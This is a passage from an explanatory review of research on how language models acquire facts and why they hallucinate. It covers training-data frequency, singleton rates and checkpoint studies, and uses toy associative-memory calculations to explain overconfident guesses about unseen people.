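### Starting with a small group

If uneven data help during the plateau and even data help afterwards, it makes sense to change the data partway through. Zucchet and colleagues first trained a model on biographies of a small group of people for a fixed period, which they call a warm-up, and then on the whole population, with each person appearing equally often.

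With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, the model reached 94.92% accuracy. People had 16 biographies on average, though those outside the starting group had fewer.

Zucchet and colleagues tested whether the warm-up helps only because the model spends more of its time on fewer people. They trained another model on just 83,000 people for the same number of steps. It answered 97.72% of questions about them correctly, but it had never seen the other 45,000 people, so its accuracy over all 128,000 would be 63.26%. The model with the warm-up had learned about one and a half times as many facts from the same number of biographies.

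It must have learned something from the starting group that also helped with everyone else, probably to attend to the name. In another experiment, Zucchet and colleagues split 64,000 people into groups and trained on one group after another. The model learned each new group more easily than the last, until the learning rate became too low, and they attribute this to its improving attention. It also forgot the earlier groups quickly, so it mostly retained the ability to learn such facts.

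The toy model can't show this effect because it has a separate attention weight for each subject, so learning to attend to France doesn't help it attend to Spain. In a real transformer, the same attention layers handle every name, so training on well-known people can help the model learn to recall facts about obscure ones. When the plateau lasts for much of training, this benefit can outweigh the loss of examples about obscure people.

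If the starting group is too small, the model overfits to it. Zucchet and colleagues describe the result as preliminary and specific to their task. They also searched only a small range of warm-up settings, and the best settings for the largest populations seem to lie outside that range.

### Biographies mixed with ordinary text

Real language models train on more than biographies. Gu and colleagues trained models of various sizes on a mixture of synthetic biographies and web text. Each invented person had five facts, and the wording of each biography changed every time it appeared.

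Recall rose sharply once biographies made up a large enough share of the training text. A 70-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 320,000 people recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 25% or less of its training text, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only when their share was above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 1.28 million people had an accuracy near zero at a share of 30%, and 80% at a share of 40%. Model size had a similar effect. With the share held fixed, small models recalled almost nothing, and models above a certain size recalled most of the facts.

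More training hardly helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model on a mix containing 20% biographies until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. By contrast, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model only on biographies of 83,000 people, and it recalled 98% of the facts after about 25 biographies per person.

How often the facts appear explains only part of this. Halving the biographies' share of the text makes each person appear half as often per training step, so learning should take twice as long. Gu and colleagues found this pattern for shares above 40%. Below 40%, training time rose much faster as the share fell, at least exponentially.

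They attribute the thresholds to competition for storage between biographies and web text. Suppose biographies make up a share r of the training text, and each fact has a frequency p within the biographies. Each bit stored about a fact then lowers the overall loss by r · p bits, and this gain is the same for every fact. For web text, the gain per bit shrinks as the model moves from common patterns to rarer ones. A model that allocates its capacity optimally will therefore use it all for web text until the gain per bit falls to about r · p, and only then start on the biographies. A small model runs out of capacity before that point, so it stores none of the biographical facts.

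A model can leave facts unstored even if it has more than enough room for all of them. Theorem 7 of Nichani and colleagues doesn't show this, because its learner has nothing to store except facts. In the theory of Gu and colleagues, the best model below the threshold has the same loss on the facts as a model with no information about them, and more training on the same mixture doesn't lower it.

The theory also predicts how common a fact must be for a model of a given size to learn it. If the loss on web text falls with model size N as a power law with exponent β, this threshold frequency is proportional to 1/N^(1+β). Gu and colleagues measured β as 0.283, so a model twice as large should be able to learn facts 2.4 times rarer. To test this, they mixed biographies of 10,000 people into the training data at very uneven frequencies. The measured exponent was 1.152 instead of the predicted 1.283,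 so doubling model size let the model learn facts 2.2 times rarer.

The theory assumes that a model has trained long enough to reach the lowest loss its capacity allows. No finite experiment can confirm that a model below the threshold would never learn the facts, since it might just need more training than is practical. But the measured exponent is evidence for the storage explanation, because slow learning alone gives no reason to expect that value.

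*What the Loss Curve Misses*, a 2026 study using invented biographies, found that pre-training with four-bit numbers, a low-precision format that needs less computation, slowed the learning of rare facts.

Gu and colleagues also found that a model can learn more facts if its training data contain fewer people. When biographies make up a fixed share of the data, leaving some people out makes the others appear more often. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from all 1.28 million people at shares of up to 30%. Keeping a random quarter of the people raised its accuracy to 23.5%, and keeping half raised it to 37.5%. Accuracy peaked at 39.8% with 720,000 people. With 800,000 it was near zero, although each person appeared only 10% less often.

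This resembles the benefit of a warm-up, but training never returned to the people who were left out. The model's accuracy may be higher only because the remaining people appeared more often, so the experiment doesn't test whether learning about them would have made the omitted people easier to learn about.

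## What trained models say about people they have never seen

Zucchet and colleagues invented another 16,000 people, left them out of the training data, and tested the model on them throughout training. They recorded its loss and accuracy, the probability it gave to its most likely token, and the entropy of its predictions.

### Above the baseline

The training data contain nothing about the held-out people, so the best available prediction for them is the population statistics. Any other prediction raises the loss:

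average loss on held-out people = H + average of Σ p(a | r) ln [ p(a | r) / p̂(a | name, r) ]

H is the no-knowledge baseline. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the model's prediction matches the population statistics and positive otherwise. In these biographies, all answers to a relation are equally common, so a model can depart from the statistics only by favouring some answers over others.

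During the plateau, the model bases its predictions for everyone only on the relation, and it is not overconfident about people it has never seen. Shortly after the plateau, as it begins to recall facts about the people in its training data, its loss on the held-out people rises above the baseline. It now favours particular answers for these people, although its training data contained nothing about them.

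A model can strongly prefer one answer even when its loss is only slightly above the baseline. There are 100 possible university majors, so the baseline for majors is 4.61 nats. A model that gave 30% probability to one arbitrary major and spread the rest evenly would have a loss of 4.91 nats, only 0.3 above the baseline.

The model is still less confident about held-out people than about people it has trained on: its most likely token has a lower probability, and its predictions have higher entropy. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that these hallucinations are somewhat detectable, though they call the experiment a preliminary exploration. Progressively increasing the population size made little difference to the measurements.

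### Two errors with the same name

Nichani and colleagues use the word "hallucination" for the guesses on the plateau, and Zucchet and colleagues use it for this later overconfidence. More training on the people in the training data corrects the guesses about them, but it can't correct the overconfidence about everyone else.

An uninformed guess is wrong equally often with either error, but the two errors would look different to someone who asked for a person's major twice. On the plateau, two sampled answers match one time in a hundred. Once the model gives one major a higher probability than the others, the answers match more often, and a user who takes agreement as a sign of knowledge is more likely to be misled.

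### A memory with 900 names

A linear associative memory may explain why learning about some people creates preferences about others. The example below illustrates this with made-up numbers, not measurements of a trained model.

Suppose the memory stores 900 names, and each of 30 possible answers is correct for 30 of them. Every name is a random vector of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions. When we present a name x, the score of an answer is the sum of the overlaps, or dot products, between x and the stored names that have this answer:

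score(a) = Σ e(i) · e(x), summed over the stored names i whose answer is a

A name's overlap with itself is 1. The overlap between two different names varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√1024, or about 0.03. Adding up 30 such overlaps gives noise with a standard deviation of √30/32, or about 0.17. *Attention over noisy examples* (2026) uses the same Gaussian approximation to study a more elaborate memory.

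A stored name therefore gives its correct answer a score of about 1, give or take 0.17. The scores of the other 29 answers are only noise, and the largest is typically about 0.35, so the correct answer almost always scores highest.

For an unseen name, all 30 scores are noise, and the largest is again about 0.35. Accidental overlaps with the stored names determine which answer gets the largest score. The same name always produces the same top-scoring answer, but that answer varies from name to name.

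The scores still have to become probabilities. If we exponentiate them as they are and divide by the total, a stored name's correct answer gets only 8.5%, because 29 wrong answers share the rest. To recall facts with confidence, the model has to multiply all the scores by a larger number first:

| Multiplier | Stored name: correct answer | Unseen name: favourite answer | Loss on unseen names (baseline 3.40) |
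|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 4.7% | 3.42 nats |
| 5 | 75% | 14% | 3.75 nats |
| 10 | 98% | about 33% | 4.7 nats |

Raising the multiplier from 1 to 10 lowers the loss on stored names from 2.47 to about 0.02 nats, so training tends to raise it. The same change amplifies the noise for unseen names, which makes the model favour one answer. Training doesn't correct this because those names never appear in it. The favoured answer is right one time in 30 in every row.

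In both the illustration and the experiment, overconfidence about strangers develops together with recall and stays weaker than confidence about known people.

It also predicts a smaller confidence gap in a more crowded memory. With 3,600 names instead of 900, the noise doubles and the highest score for an unseen name rises to about 0.7, much closer to 1. Zucchet and colleagues make the same prediction for a linear memory of fixed size and leave it to future work. Their measurements changed little with a larger population, but their default model had room for far more facts than it was learning, so it may never have been crowded.

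Experiments on fine-tuning, a further stage of training on new examples, provide some indirect evidence for interference. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats each new fact as an addition to an associative memory, where the addition damages old facts more if its subject's vector overlaps more with theirs. When the new subjects were random identifier strings, which overlap little with real names, the model forgot at most 4 percentage points of its old facts, even after a million additions. It forgot far more when the new subjects had meaningful names. The evidence is indirect because these experiments test how new facts interfere with stored ones, while a held-out name suffers interference from stored facts, though both effects depend on overlap.

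### Strangers with familiar names

The names in the illustration are completely random, but names in the biographies share parts. If the held-out names come from the same lists as the others, each held-out person has the same last name as about 64 of the 64,000 people in the training data, and about one held-out person in five shares two of the three parts of their name with someone in that data.

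Such near-namesakes could have a large effect. Suppose a name's vector is the sum of the vectors for its three parts, rescaled to length 1. A stranger who shares two name parts with a stored person then overlaps with that person by about 0.67, far above the noise. If the multiplier is 10 and no other stored person shares any part of the stranger's name, the memory would give the stored person's answer a probability of around 80%.

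A trained network could learn to require all three parts of a name instead of combining them so simply. Zucchet and colleagues do not determine which known people influence the predictions for unseen ones, or what kind of similarity matters. One could find out by checking how often the model gives an unseen person the birthplace of a known person with a nearly identical name.

### Why the missing mass doesn't explain the result

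Almost no one was missing from the training data in this experiment. With 32 biographies per person on average, the chance that a particular person never appeared is e^(−32), about one in 80 trillion. The expected singleton rate is equally small, so the lower bounds of Kalai and Vempala and of Kalai and colleagues do not imply that the model must make any errors. Even with 256,000 people and the same total number of biographies, only about 86 people would be missing.

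The held-out people don't count towards the missing mass because they are outside the population the source draws on. The version of the bound with prompts doesn't cover them either, because it assumes that prompts have the same distribution as in training.

The argument that training makes a model calibrated also covers only people who appear in the source's text, because overconfidence about anyone else doesn't raise the loss.

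If the source had instead covered all 80,000 people and the training data had happened to miss these 16,000, the missing mass would be 20%. The bounds would then apply, although the model's overconfidence would weaken their guarantee.

### Evidence for a default guess

Other experiments suggest that networks make less confident predictions when an input is unfamiliar. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. As the test inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved towards the single prediction that would minimise the training loss if it were given for every input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each answer in the training data.

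They trace the effect to the later layers. An unfamiliar input produces a vector that fits the layers' weights poorly, so the signal shrinks as it passes through. The output then depends mostly on the network's built-in constants, which approximate the best constant prediction. They also find exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a network.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a related pattern in Meta's pre-trained language model Llama 2 7B. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by how poorly the model answered it before fine-tuning. They argue that the model can't easily learn the answers to unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning, so it lowers its loss with a "blind guess" that fits those questions as a group. It then makes the same guess on unfamiliar test questions. This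 is much like relation-only prediction on the plateau, except that the default comes from the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples instead of the whole population.

They tested the idea on a multiple-choice exam by changing only the unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data. When the correct answers to all examples were spread evenly over the letters A to D, the model's average prediction on unfamiliar questions approached 25% for each letter. When the answers to the unfamiliar examples were half B and half C, with the familiar examples still evenly spread, the average prediction on unfamiliar questions approached 50% B and 50% C.

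Trivia questions gave a similar result. When the unfamiliar training examples had "I don't know" as their answer, the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned to random examples instead, how often the model abstained didn't depend on familiarity.

Reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards instead of example answers, also changed the default. In one version of the exam, a correct answer earned 2 points, while an error or an abstention lost 3. A random guess among four letters then averages −1.75 points, which is better than abstaining, and the model guessed. When abstaining carried no penalty, it abstained.

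*The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) examined language models with 0.4 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that a single direction in their output weights encodes how common each token is. The models rely more on these frequencies when the context is uninformative. This reliance fell as a coherent article went on, stayed high when the words were shuffled, and jumped when the text switched to a different article. The result confirms that models have a fallback, but a cruder one than the population statistics for a relation. The most common tokens are punctuation marks and words like "the", and "was born in" already rules most of them out. The paper didn't test what models predict about an unknown person's birthplace.

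Studies of wrong answers from larger models don't point to a single default either. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones. Random draws from the population statistics would produce about 50%, so these figures alone don't show a strong bias towards popular answers. Between 20% and 40% of the wrong answers appeared alongside the question's subject more often than the correct answer did, which suggests that some errors come from associations with that subject. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested whether models choose the more famous of two scientists. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61% of all questions, but in only 45% to 57% of those the models got wrong.

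Interference can also cause a model to give a wrong answer about a fact it has learned. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) attributes such errors to keywords in the prompt that favour competing answers and together outweigh the right one. These errors are different from guesses about people missing from the model's training data.

### False memories as blends

In the linear memory, the output for an unseen name is a weighted mixture of all the stored answers. Something similar happens in Hopfield networks, where storing patterns also creates unintended memories that overlap with several of them. Researchers have known this since the first work on these networks, according to *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (2025).

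*Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (Hoover, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies a memory model in which false memories coexist with perfect true ones. The model is a type of dense associative memory, a high-capacity descendant of the Hopfield network that assigns an energy to every possible state. Recall starts from a cue and moves downhill in energy to the nearest minimum, which is normally a stored pattern. In this version, each pattern affects the energy only within a fixed radius. Where these regions overlap, an extra minimum, or false memory, can form exactly at the average of their patterns.

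Suppose a memory stores two patterns, each surrounded by a region of radius R. Both patterns can be retrieved if they are more than R apart, and their regions overlap if they are less than 2R apart. Between these distances, the memory has three minima, one at each pattern and one at a blend halfway between them. A cue near the midpoint leads to the blend. This kind of false memory can therefore appear in a network that isn't over capacity, unlike the classical kind, which appears when a network stores too many patterns.

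Hoover and colleagues call these blends the memory-system analogue of hallucinations. The analogy is limited because they tested stored images and random vectors, not a language model's facts. Two images can be averaged into another image, but a language model that mixes two people's birthplaces splits its probability between two cities and then names one. Their memory also differs from a language model when a cue is far from everything stored, because the energy there is flat and the cue retrieves nothing.

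### What would reconcile the findings

Held-out names may not be unfamiliar enough to trigger the default. They appear in ordinary biographies and probably consist of familiar parts, so only someone who remembered the whole list of people could tell them apart from the rest. Kang and colleagues (2024) leave such partly familiar inputs as an open question. In the linear memory, an input that produced a vector one-tenth as long would cut the effective multiplier from 10 to 1 and the favourite's probability from about 33% to 4.7%. One could test this on the biography models with increasingly strange names, from new combinations of known parts to random strings. If distance explains the difference, overconfidence should fall as the names become stranger.

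Averaging may explain another part of the disagreement. The linear memory favours some answer for every unseen name, but across many names it favours each of the 30 answers equally often, so its average prediction matches the population statistics. Similarly, a model that put all its probability on B for half of the unfamiliar exam questions and on C for the other half would average 50% for each. Kang and colleagues also plotted the spread of predictions from question to question, which is more informative here than the averages. For the biography models, a useful test would be to compare the average prediction over all held-out people with the population statistics. The preferences depend on the name if the average matches those statistics while individual predictions have favourites, whereas an average that itself favours certain cities would mean the model has a distorted default.

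The training data also differ. Kang and colleagues' fine-tuning examples included many questions the model couldn't answer, so it could learn how to respond to them. Once the biography models had left the plateau, their training data contained practically no new people, so little in their training encouraged caution about people they had never seen.

Adding strangers to the training data might not be enough by itself. If 20% of the linear memory's training examples concerned names it had never stored, the multiplier with the lowest average loss would be about 7, and the loss on unseen names would be about 4.1 nats, still well above the baseline of 3.40. The same multiplier applies to both groups, so the memory can't make confident predictions about known people and cautious ones about strangers. To do both, a model has to detect that a name is unfamiliar and weaken its scores for that name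 alone. Training the biography models with a steady supply of people who appear only once would show whether they learn to do this.

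## Experiments that vary how many facts appear only once

The statistical bound uses the singleton rate, the share of the training data made up of facts that appear only once, because it indicates how much the data left out. If the bound describes real models, raising the singleton rate should raise the rate of falsehoods. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this on a very simple model and then on a large one. They call a fact that occurs exactly once a "monofact".

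### Film facts in a bigram model

Miao and Kearns took 20,000 facts from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They made a random number of copies of each fact and drew 5,000 training examples from this pool. By drawing the number of copies from a Pareto distribution, which gives a few facts many copies and most facts very few, they could vary the singleton rate from about 0% to 80%.

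The main model was a bigram model, which picks each item according to how often it followed the previous item in the training data. It generated 5,000 lists, and any list that wasn't among the 20,000 facts counted as a hallucination.

Because Miao and Kearns built the source themselves, they knew the true probability of every fact and could measure miscalibration much as Kalai and Vempala define it. They put statements into the same bin if the model gave them probabilities within about 10% of each other.

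Hallucination rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to 45%, as the singleton rate rose from 0% to 80%. At an 80% singleton rate, the hallucination rate was therefore only a little more than half the singleton rate. The bound allows this because it subtracts the model's miscalibration and a safety margin, about 10 points for 5,000 examples, from the singleton rate. For the bound to hold there, miscalibration must have been about 25 points or more. Miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate, and Miao and Kearns say they treat the bound as an approximation. Their results are better evidence that hallucination rises with the singleton rate than of how much it rises.

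The relationship was much weaker when the numbers of copies followed a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The singleton rate then stayed between 70% and 90% whatever the settings. A rate in this range is to be expected, since 5,000 draws from 20,000 equally common facts give a singleton rate of about 78%.

A bigram model learns by counting, so one pass over the data is enough, and slow learning can't explain its errors. But it can't store a six-part fact. It picks the year based only on the genre, so it can give a science-fiction film from 2024 the year of one from 1999, even if both films were in its training data. It also can't produce a title it has never seen, so none of its hallucinations are guesses about films missing from the training data.

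Uneven frequencies reduce this kind of mix-up directly. If one film accounts for most of the science-fiction examples, the year that follows "Science Fiction" will usually be correct. Miao and Kearns give a similar explanation and report that models with longer contexts generally hallucinated less when other factors stayed the same. A longer context adds no films to the training data, so some of the bigram model's errors must come from its short context.

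### Counting some examples twice

Miao and Kearns then kept the training data fixed and changed the miscalibration. They counted some training examples twice when building the model, starting with 312 of the 5,000 and working up to all of them. They calculated the singleton rate from the original data, so it didn't change.

Duplicating half of the examples raises their share of the total from one half to two thirds, although the source produces those facts no more often. If a model repeated its examples in these proportions, it would give the duplicated half about 17 percentage points too much probability. Duplicating all the examples has no effect, because every share stays the same.

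Miscalibration jumped when Miao and Kearns doubled the first 312 examples, 6% of the data. It stayed high as they doubled more, and returned to its starting level as they approached all 5,000. Hallucination fell by as much as 50% while miscalibration was high, and it fell most when the singleton rate was high. They conclude that developers, who usually remove duplicates from training data, might do better to put some back after pre-training.

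This is good evidence for the trade-off in the bound, but the benefit is limited. The doubling teaches the model nothing about any missing film. The model repeats the doubled facts more often and produces fewer new combinations, which fits Das and Srivastava's finding that the rate of falsehoods tracks how often a model produces new statements. The experiment also left the choice of film to the model, so it doesn't test whether doubling other films would help when a user asks about a particular one.

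### Statements that nobody could guess

For the larger model, Miao and Kearns used Google's Gemini and wrote a million statements about invented meetings. Each statement combined a ten-digit day number, two made-up participants, a made-up city, a made-up language and a secret message of 16 random bytes. They put more than a thousand of these statements into a prompt as examples, without training Gemini on them, and had it generate statements from those.

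With Pareto frequencies, hallucination rose consistently as the singleton rate in the prompt went from 10% to 90%. With Gaussian frequencies, the singleton rate again ranged only from 70% to 90%, and hallucination showed no relationship to it.

Sixteen random bytes can take about 3 × 10³⁸ values, so a statement with a newly invented message is practically certain to be false. The experiment therefore measures how often Gemini writes something new instead of copying. Gemini may be imitating the prompt, where a low singleton rate means that many statements are repeats. Its parameters never changed, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model stores facts during training.

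### Materials and DNA

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) considered what the missing mass means for discovery. True statements that nobody has found yet are also missing from the training data, so a model that never goes beyond its data can't make discoveries. They drop Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen claims are equally likely to be true, and instead suppose a "frontier" of plausible candidates. If each candidate on the frontier has a 20% chance of being true, a model that guesses among them should produce four falsehoods for every discovery.

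They fine-tuned two openly available models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, so their results concern fine-tuning rather than pre-training. In the materials task, the model receives a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a description of a crystal's geometry, and must name the exact formula. In the genomics task, it must find a single edit to a stretch of DNA that changes gene activity in a specified way.

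Uzunoglu and colleagues set the singleton rate by selecting training examples, using values from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The first training stage used 10,000 examples for materials and 20,000 for genomics, and the second used 4,000 examples with written-out reasoning. Every model in the main experiments was trained on each example once per stage.

Discoveries increased with the singleton rate in both fields. In one set of materials tests, gpt-oss-20b found the right formula within 16 attempts for 21.3% of the problems when the singleton rate was 0%, and for 27.8% when it was 100%. A higher singleton rate usually also means more varied data, so a control experiment used data sets that each had 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 sets of elements. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate.

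Falsehoods increased with the singleton rate when the test materials were held out from the same database snapshot as the training data. For materials that entered the database later, 98% to 99% of the answers were new at every singleton rate, and a higher rate meant fewer falsehoods and more discoveries among them. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that the theory covers only the distribution that produced the training data, and the later materials had a noticeably different mix of elements.

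Falsehoods also increased with the singleton rate when the models answered questions from their own training data, according to an appendix. The correct answers were in that data, so missing facts can't explain these errors. The models saw each example only once per training stage and may not have stored it.

### What counts as the same fact

The singleton rate depends on what counts as the same fact. Uzunoglu and colleagues count a material as a singleton if no other training example has the same set of elements. Water and hydrogen peroxide both consist of hydrogen and oxygen, so if both are in the training data, neither is a singleton, even though their formulas are different facts. For DNA, they count a sequence as a singleton if no other sequence overlaps with it by more than 150 of its 200 letters, and a different cut-off would give a different rate.

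These choices are at least explicit, and a program can apply them consistently. On the web, however, one page may say that Maria Lind was born in Oslo while another calls her a native of Norway's capital. A program that compares wording would count these two mentions of one fact as two facts that each occur once. If two people called Maria Lind were both born in Oslo, it could make the opposite mistake and count two facts as one. None of these experiments measures the singleton rate of a web-scale corpus.

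In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by training only on a database of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an answer. They note that even text without duplicates can state the same information many times in different words, whereas their database lists each fact once.

Listing each fact only once makes the facts easy to count, but the singleton rate then no longer indicates how many facts are missing. It is always 100% for a list without repeats, even if the list is complete. The Good-Turing estimate requires independent draws in which common facts can repeat.

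### A floor doesn't identify the cause

Even with a perfect count of singletons, the results would be hard to interpret, because the bound is only a minimum error rate. A model on the plateau that gets 99% of birthplaces wrong satisfies the bound whether the singleton rate is 5% or 50%. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when the training data contain mistakes, a case their proof leaves out. A hallucination rate above the bound is therefore not evidence that missing facts caused the hallucinations.

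A correlation with the singleton rate is better evidence, but slow learning predicts one too. Take the million people born in 100 cities, and compare the original 1.61 million sentences with a smaller set of 693,000. The smaller set misses half of the people, and its singleton rate is 50% instead of 20%. Suppose training stops early in both cases, when the model has learned only the people with two or more sentences:

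| Singleton rate | Training | Wrong about people in the data | Wrong about missing people | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Stopped early | 39.8% | 99% | 51.7% |
| 50% | Stopped early | 68.6% | 99% | 83.8% |
| 20% | Complete | 0% | 99% | 19.8% |
| 50% | Complete | 0% | 99% | 49.5% |

When training stops early, raising the singleton rate from 20% to 50% increases the error rate from 39.8% to 68.6%, even for people in the training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues found the same pattern on their training questions. With complete training, the only remaining errors are about people the data never mentioned.

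### Separating rarity from short training

An experiment to separate the two causes would fill in this table with results from real models. The first half of the experiment would vary how many times a model trains on the same text, which keeps the singleton rate fixed. Adding new text wouldn't work, because it would also lower the singleton rate.

The second half varies the singleton rate and trains every model until its errors about the people in its data stop falling. Models with more singletons may take more steps to reach that point, so the number of steps shouldn't be fixed across models. The models also need ample capacity for all the facts, or limited storage becomes a third explanation for their errors.

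In both halves, the experimenter has to score people in the training data separately from people whom the same source could have mentioned but didn't, because an overall error rate can't show which group the errors come from. The generator of invented biographies that Zucchet and colleagues used would suit this well, provided that the people left out came from the same random draw as the others.

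Hron and colleagues have in effect run the first half. They trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and on their smallest data set, about 6.5 million facts, they varied the training from one pass to 200. It took at least 20 passes for a model to come close to its lowest error rate on the facts it had seen. The largest and longest-trained model still got about 5% of these wrong, or 1.5% when it always gave its most probable answer. On subjects left out of the training data, no model got its error rate below 50%, and very long training eventually made it worse. So more training removed most of the errors about seen facts but not those about missing ones, as the table predicts. (The errors about missing facts are well below 99%, presumably because some answers in a real database are easy to infer or guess.)

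Their design can't provide the second half, because every fact appears once in the list. When they used a data set ten times as large, models of the same size made more errors on the facts they had been trained on. Errors rose because the models had more to learn, since the singleton rate stayed the same.

Uzunoglu and colleagues varied both factors together by repeating the second stage of the materials training with three and five passes at each singleton rate. With one pass, discoveries increased with the rate. With three or five, discoveries stayed roughly flat, while calibration error now increased with the rate. Extra passes helped when there were few singletons and hurt when there were many. Training length can therefore change the effect of the singleton rate, but for these runs they report only discoveries and calibration error, not falsehoods.

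None of these experiments carries out the second half in full. Miao and Kearns's bigram and Gemini experiments can't fill the gap, because neither involves a network that learns facts gradually over many training steps.

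## What larger language models show

A model's wrong answers in the biography experiments are easy to compare with the list of possible answers. For a large model trained on web text, the same comparison requires checkpoints (copies of the model saved during pre-training) and a count of what the training text contained. Few developers publish both their checkpoints and their training text, so much of the evidence comes from OLMo, a family of models with open training data.

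### Checkpoints saved during pre-training

Chang and colleagues (2024), in *How do large language models acquire factual knowledge during pretraining?*, found that a model gains a fact in small steps and partly forgets it between them. They tracked the probability of the correct answer, so their results don't show which wrong answers the model preferred before it learned the right one.

Two later studies measured only accuracy. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model with one billion parameters every 20,000 training steps, and the model recalled frequent facts better than rare ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same link between frequency and recall in OLMo, beginning with early checkpoints. Both results fit the toy model of Nichani and colleagues, which learns common subjects first. But a model that answered questions about rare subjects with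 nonsense could produce the same accuracy curves as one that guessed from the population statistics.

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B on 160 facts. Accuracy first reached 80% at step 25,000 for a group of mostly places, and at step 70,000 for names of people, such as film directors. The correct name was often among the ten most probable answers before it ranked first.

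That is already more than relation-only prediction, which would put the same ten names at the top for every film. The wrong names on these lists would show how much the model still relied on population statistics, but the study reports only whether the right name was listed. Some of the early success with places may also be luck, because the group includes official languages and sports, and a model that always named the most common sport would be right fairly often.

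*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined which wrong answer the model chose on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but OLMo's training text mentions France about three times as often, so a model that picks the more frequent name will answer France.

At each checkpoint, they fitted a regression that predicted the model's choices from three features: how often the training text had mentioned each name so far, which name came first in the question, and the true values. They then removed one feature at a time. The more the regression's predictions worsened, the more the model's choices depended on the removed feature.

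The first models had 163 million parameters and were trained on ordinary text plus a small share of synthetic comparisons. Their choices initially followed frequency. This effect peaked at step 200 and faded by step 1,000, after which the models tended to pick whichever name stood in a particular position in the question. They learned to answer correctly only when comparisons made up at least 0.1% of the training text. At 1%, they went straight from following frequency to answering correctly.

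The OLMo-2 models, which had no synthetic comparisons, went through these stages in largely the same order. Chan and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter model on nine kinds of comparison, each in two directions, such as "larger" and "smaller". After 9 billion tokens of training, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choice in 15 of the 18 versions. Eight of those 15 asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is typically the wrong answer, so partial knowledge of the true values can't explain the pattern. For country areas, the true values became the best predictor after about 400 billion tokens in the 32-billion-parameter model and about a trillion in the 13-billion-parameter model, while the two smaller models never learned the task.

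Chan and colleagues also retrained the small models on text that mentioned each country about equally often. The frequency stage became much weaker, and correct answers came sooner. This is good evidence that uneven frequencies cause the early errors, although, as they acknowledge, evening out the mentions also changed the topics of the text. In the biography experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, moderately uneven frequencies had the opposite effect and shortened the plateau. This is possibly because large countries are mentioned more often, so a model can use frequency as a shortcut for comparing areas, but not for recalling random birthplaces.

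This is the closest any of these checkpoint studies comes to showing that a large model learns statistics before facts. However, the statistic here is how often a name occurs anywhere in the text, which is cruder than p(answer | relation) and much like the unigram frequencies that language models learn first. The question also supplies both candidates, so the experiment can't show which country the model would name without them.

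*FictionalQA* (2025) describes further training of existing models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on text about invented events. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose almost as much for events that weren't in the training text as for events that were. The paper concludes that the models were "primarily learning distributionally, not atomically", meaning that they mostly learned what answers tend to look like, though it adds that the experiments don't prove this conclusively.

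### Components that respond to the relation alone

The toy model finds an answer by adding a score from the relation to a score from the subject. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) reports a similar sum in Pythia-2.8b, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

Researchers calculated how much each attention head directly raised the score of each answer, and which words in the prompt this contribution came from. They called a head a relation head if the relation's words contributed more than ten times as much as the subject's. When the prompt is about Germany's capital, such heads raise the scores of many cities, and Berlin's no more than the others. Subject heads respond mainly to the subject's words. One of them raises the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even if the prompt is about his country. Other heads combine both roles. One function of the feed-forward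 layers is to raise the scores of many answers that fit the relation.

To test whether relation heads ignore the subject, Chughtai and colleagues replaced the activity of the most important ones during a prompt. Performance didn't fall on average. The heads boosted a few answers more than others, but this pattern hardly changed from one subject to the next. Preliminary results suggested that the heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

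So a trained model can contain something like a relation-only guess even when it has learned the fact. The study included only prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's top ten, and it examined a finished model, so it can't show whether relation heads develop first. Checking whether the answers these heads promote match the population statistics would also require a comparison with the training text.

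Later evidence from training is mixed. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) followed GPT-2 Small and other models as they learned new facts in continued pre-training. Relation heads became a smaller share of the components involved in recall, while "mover heads", which help extract the answer, were almost absent at first and emerged during training. We would expect this if the models relied first on the relation and later on the subject.

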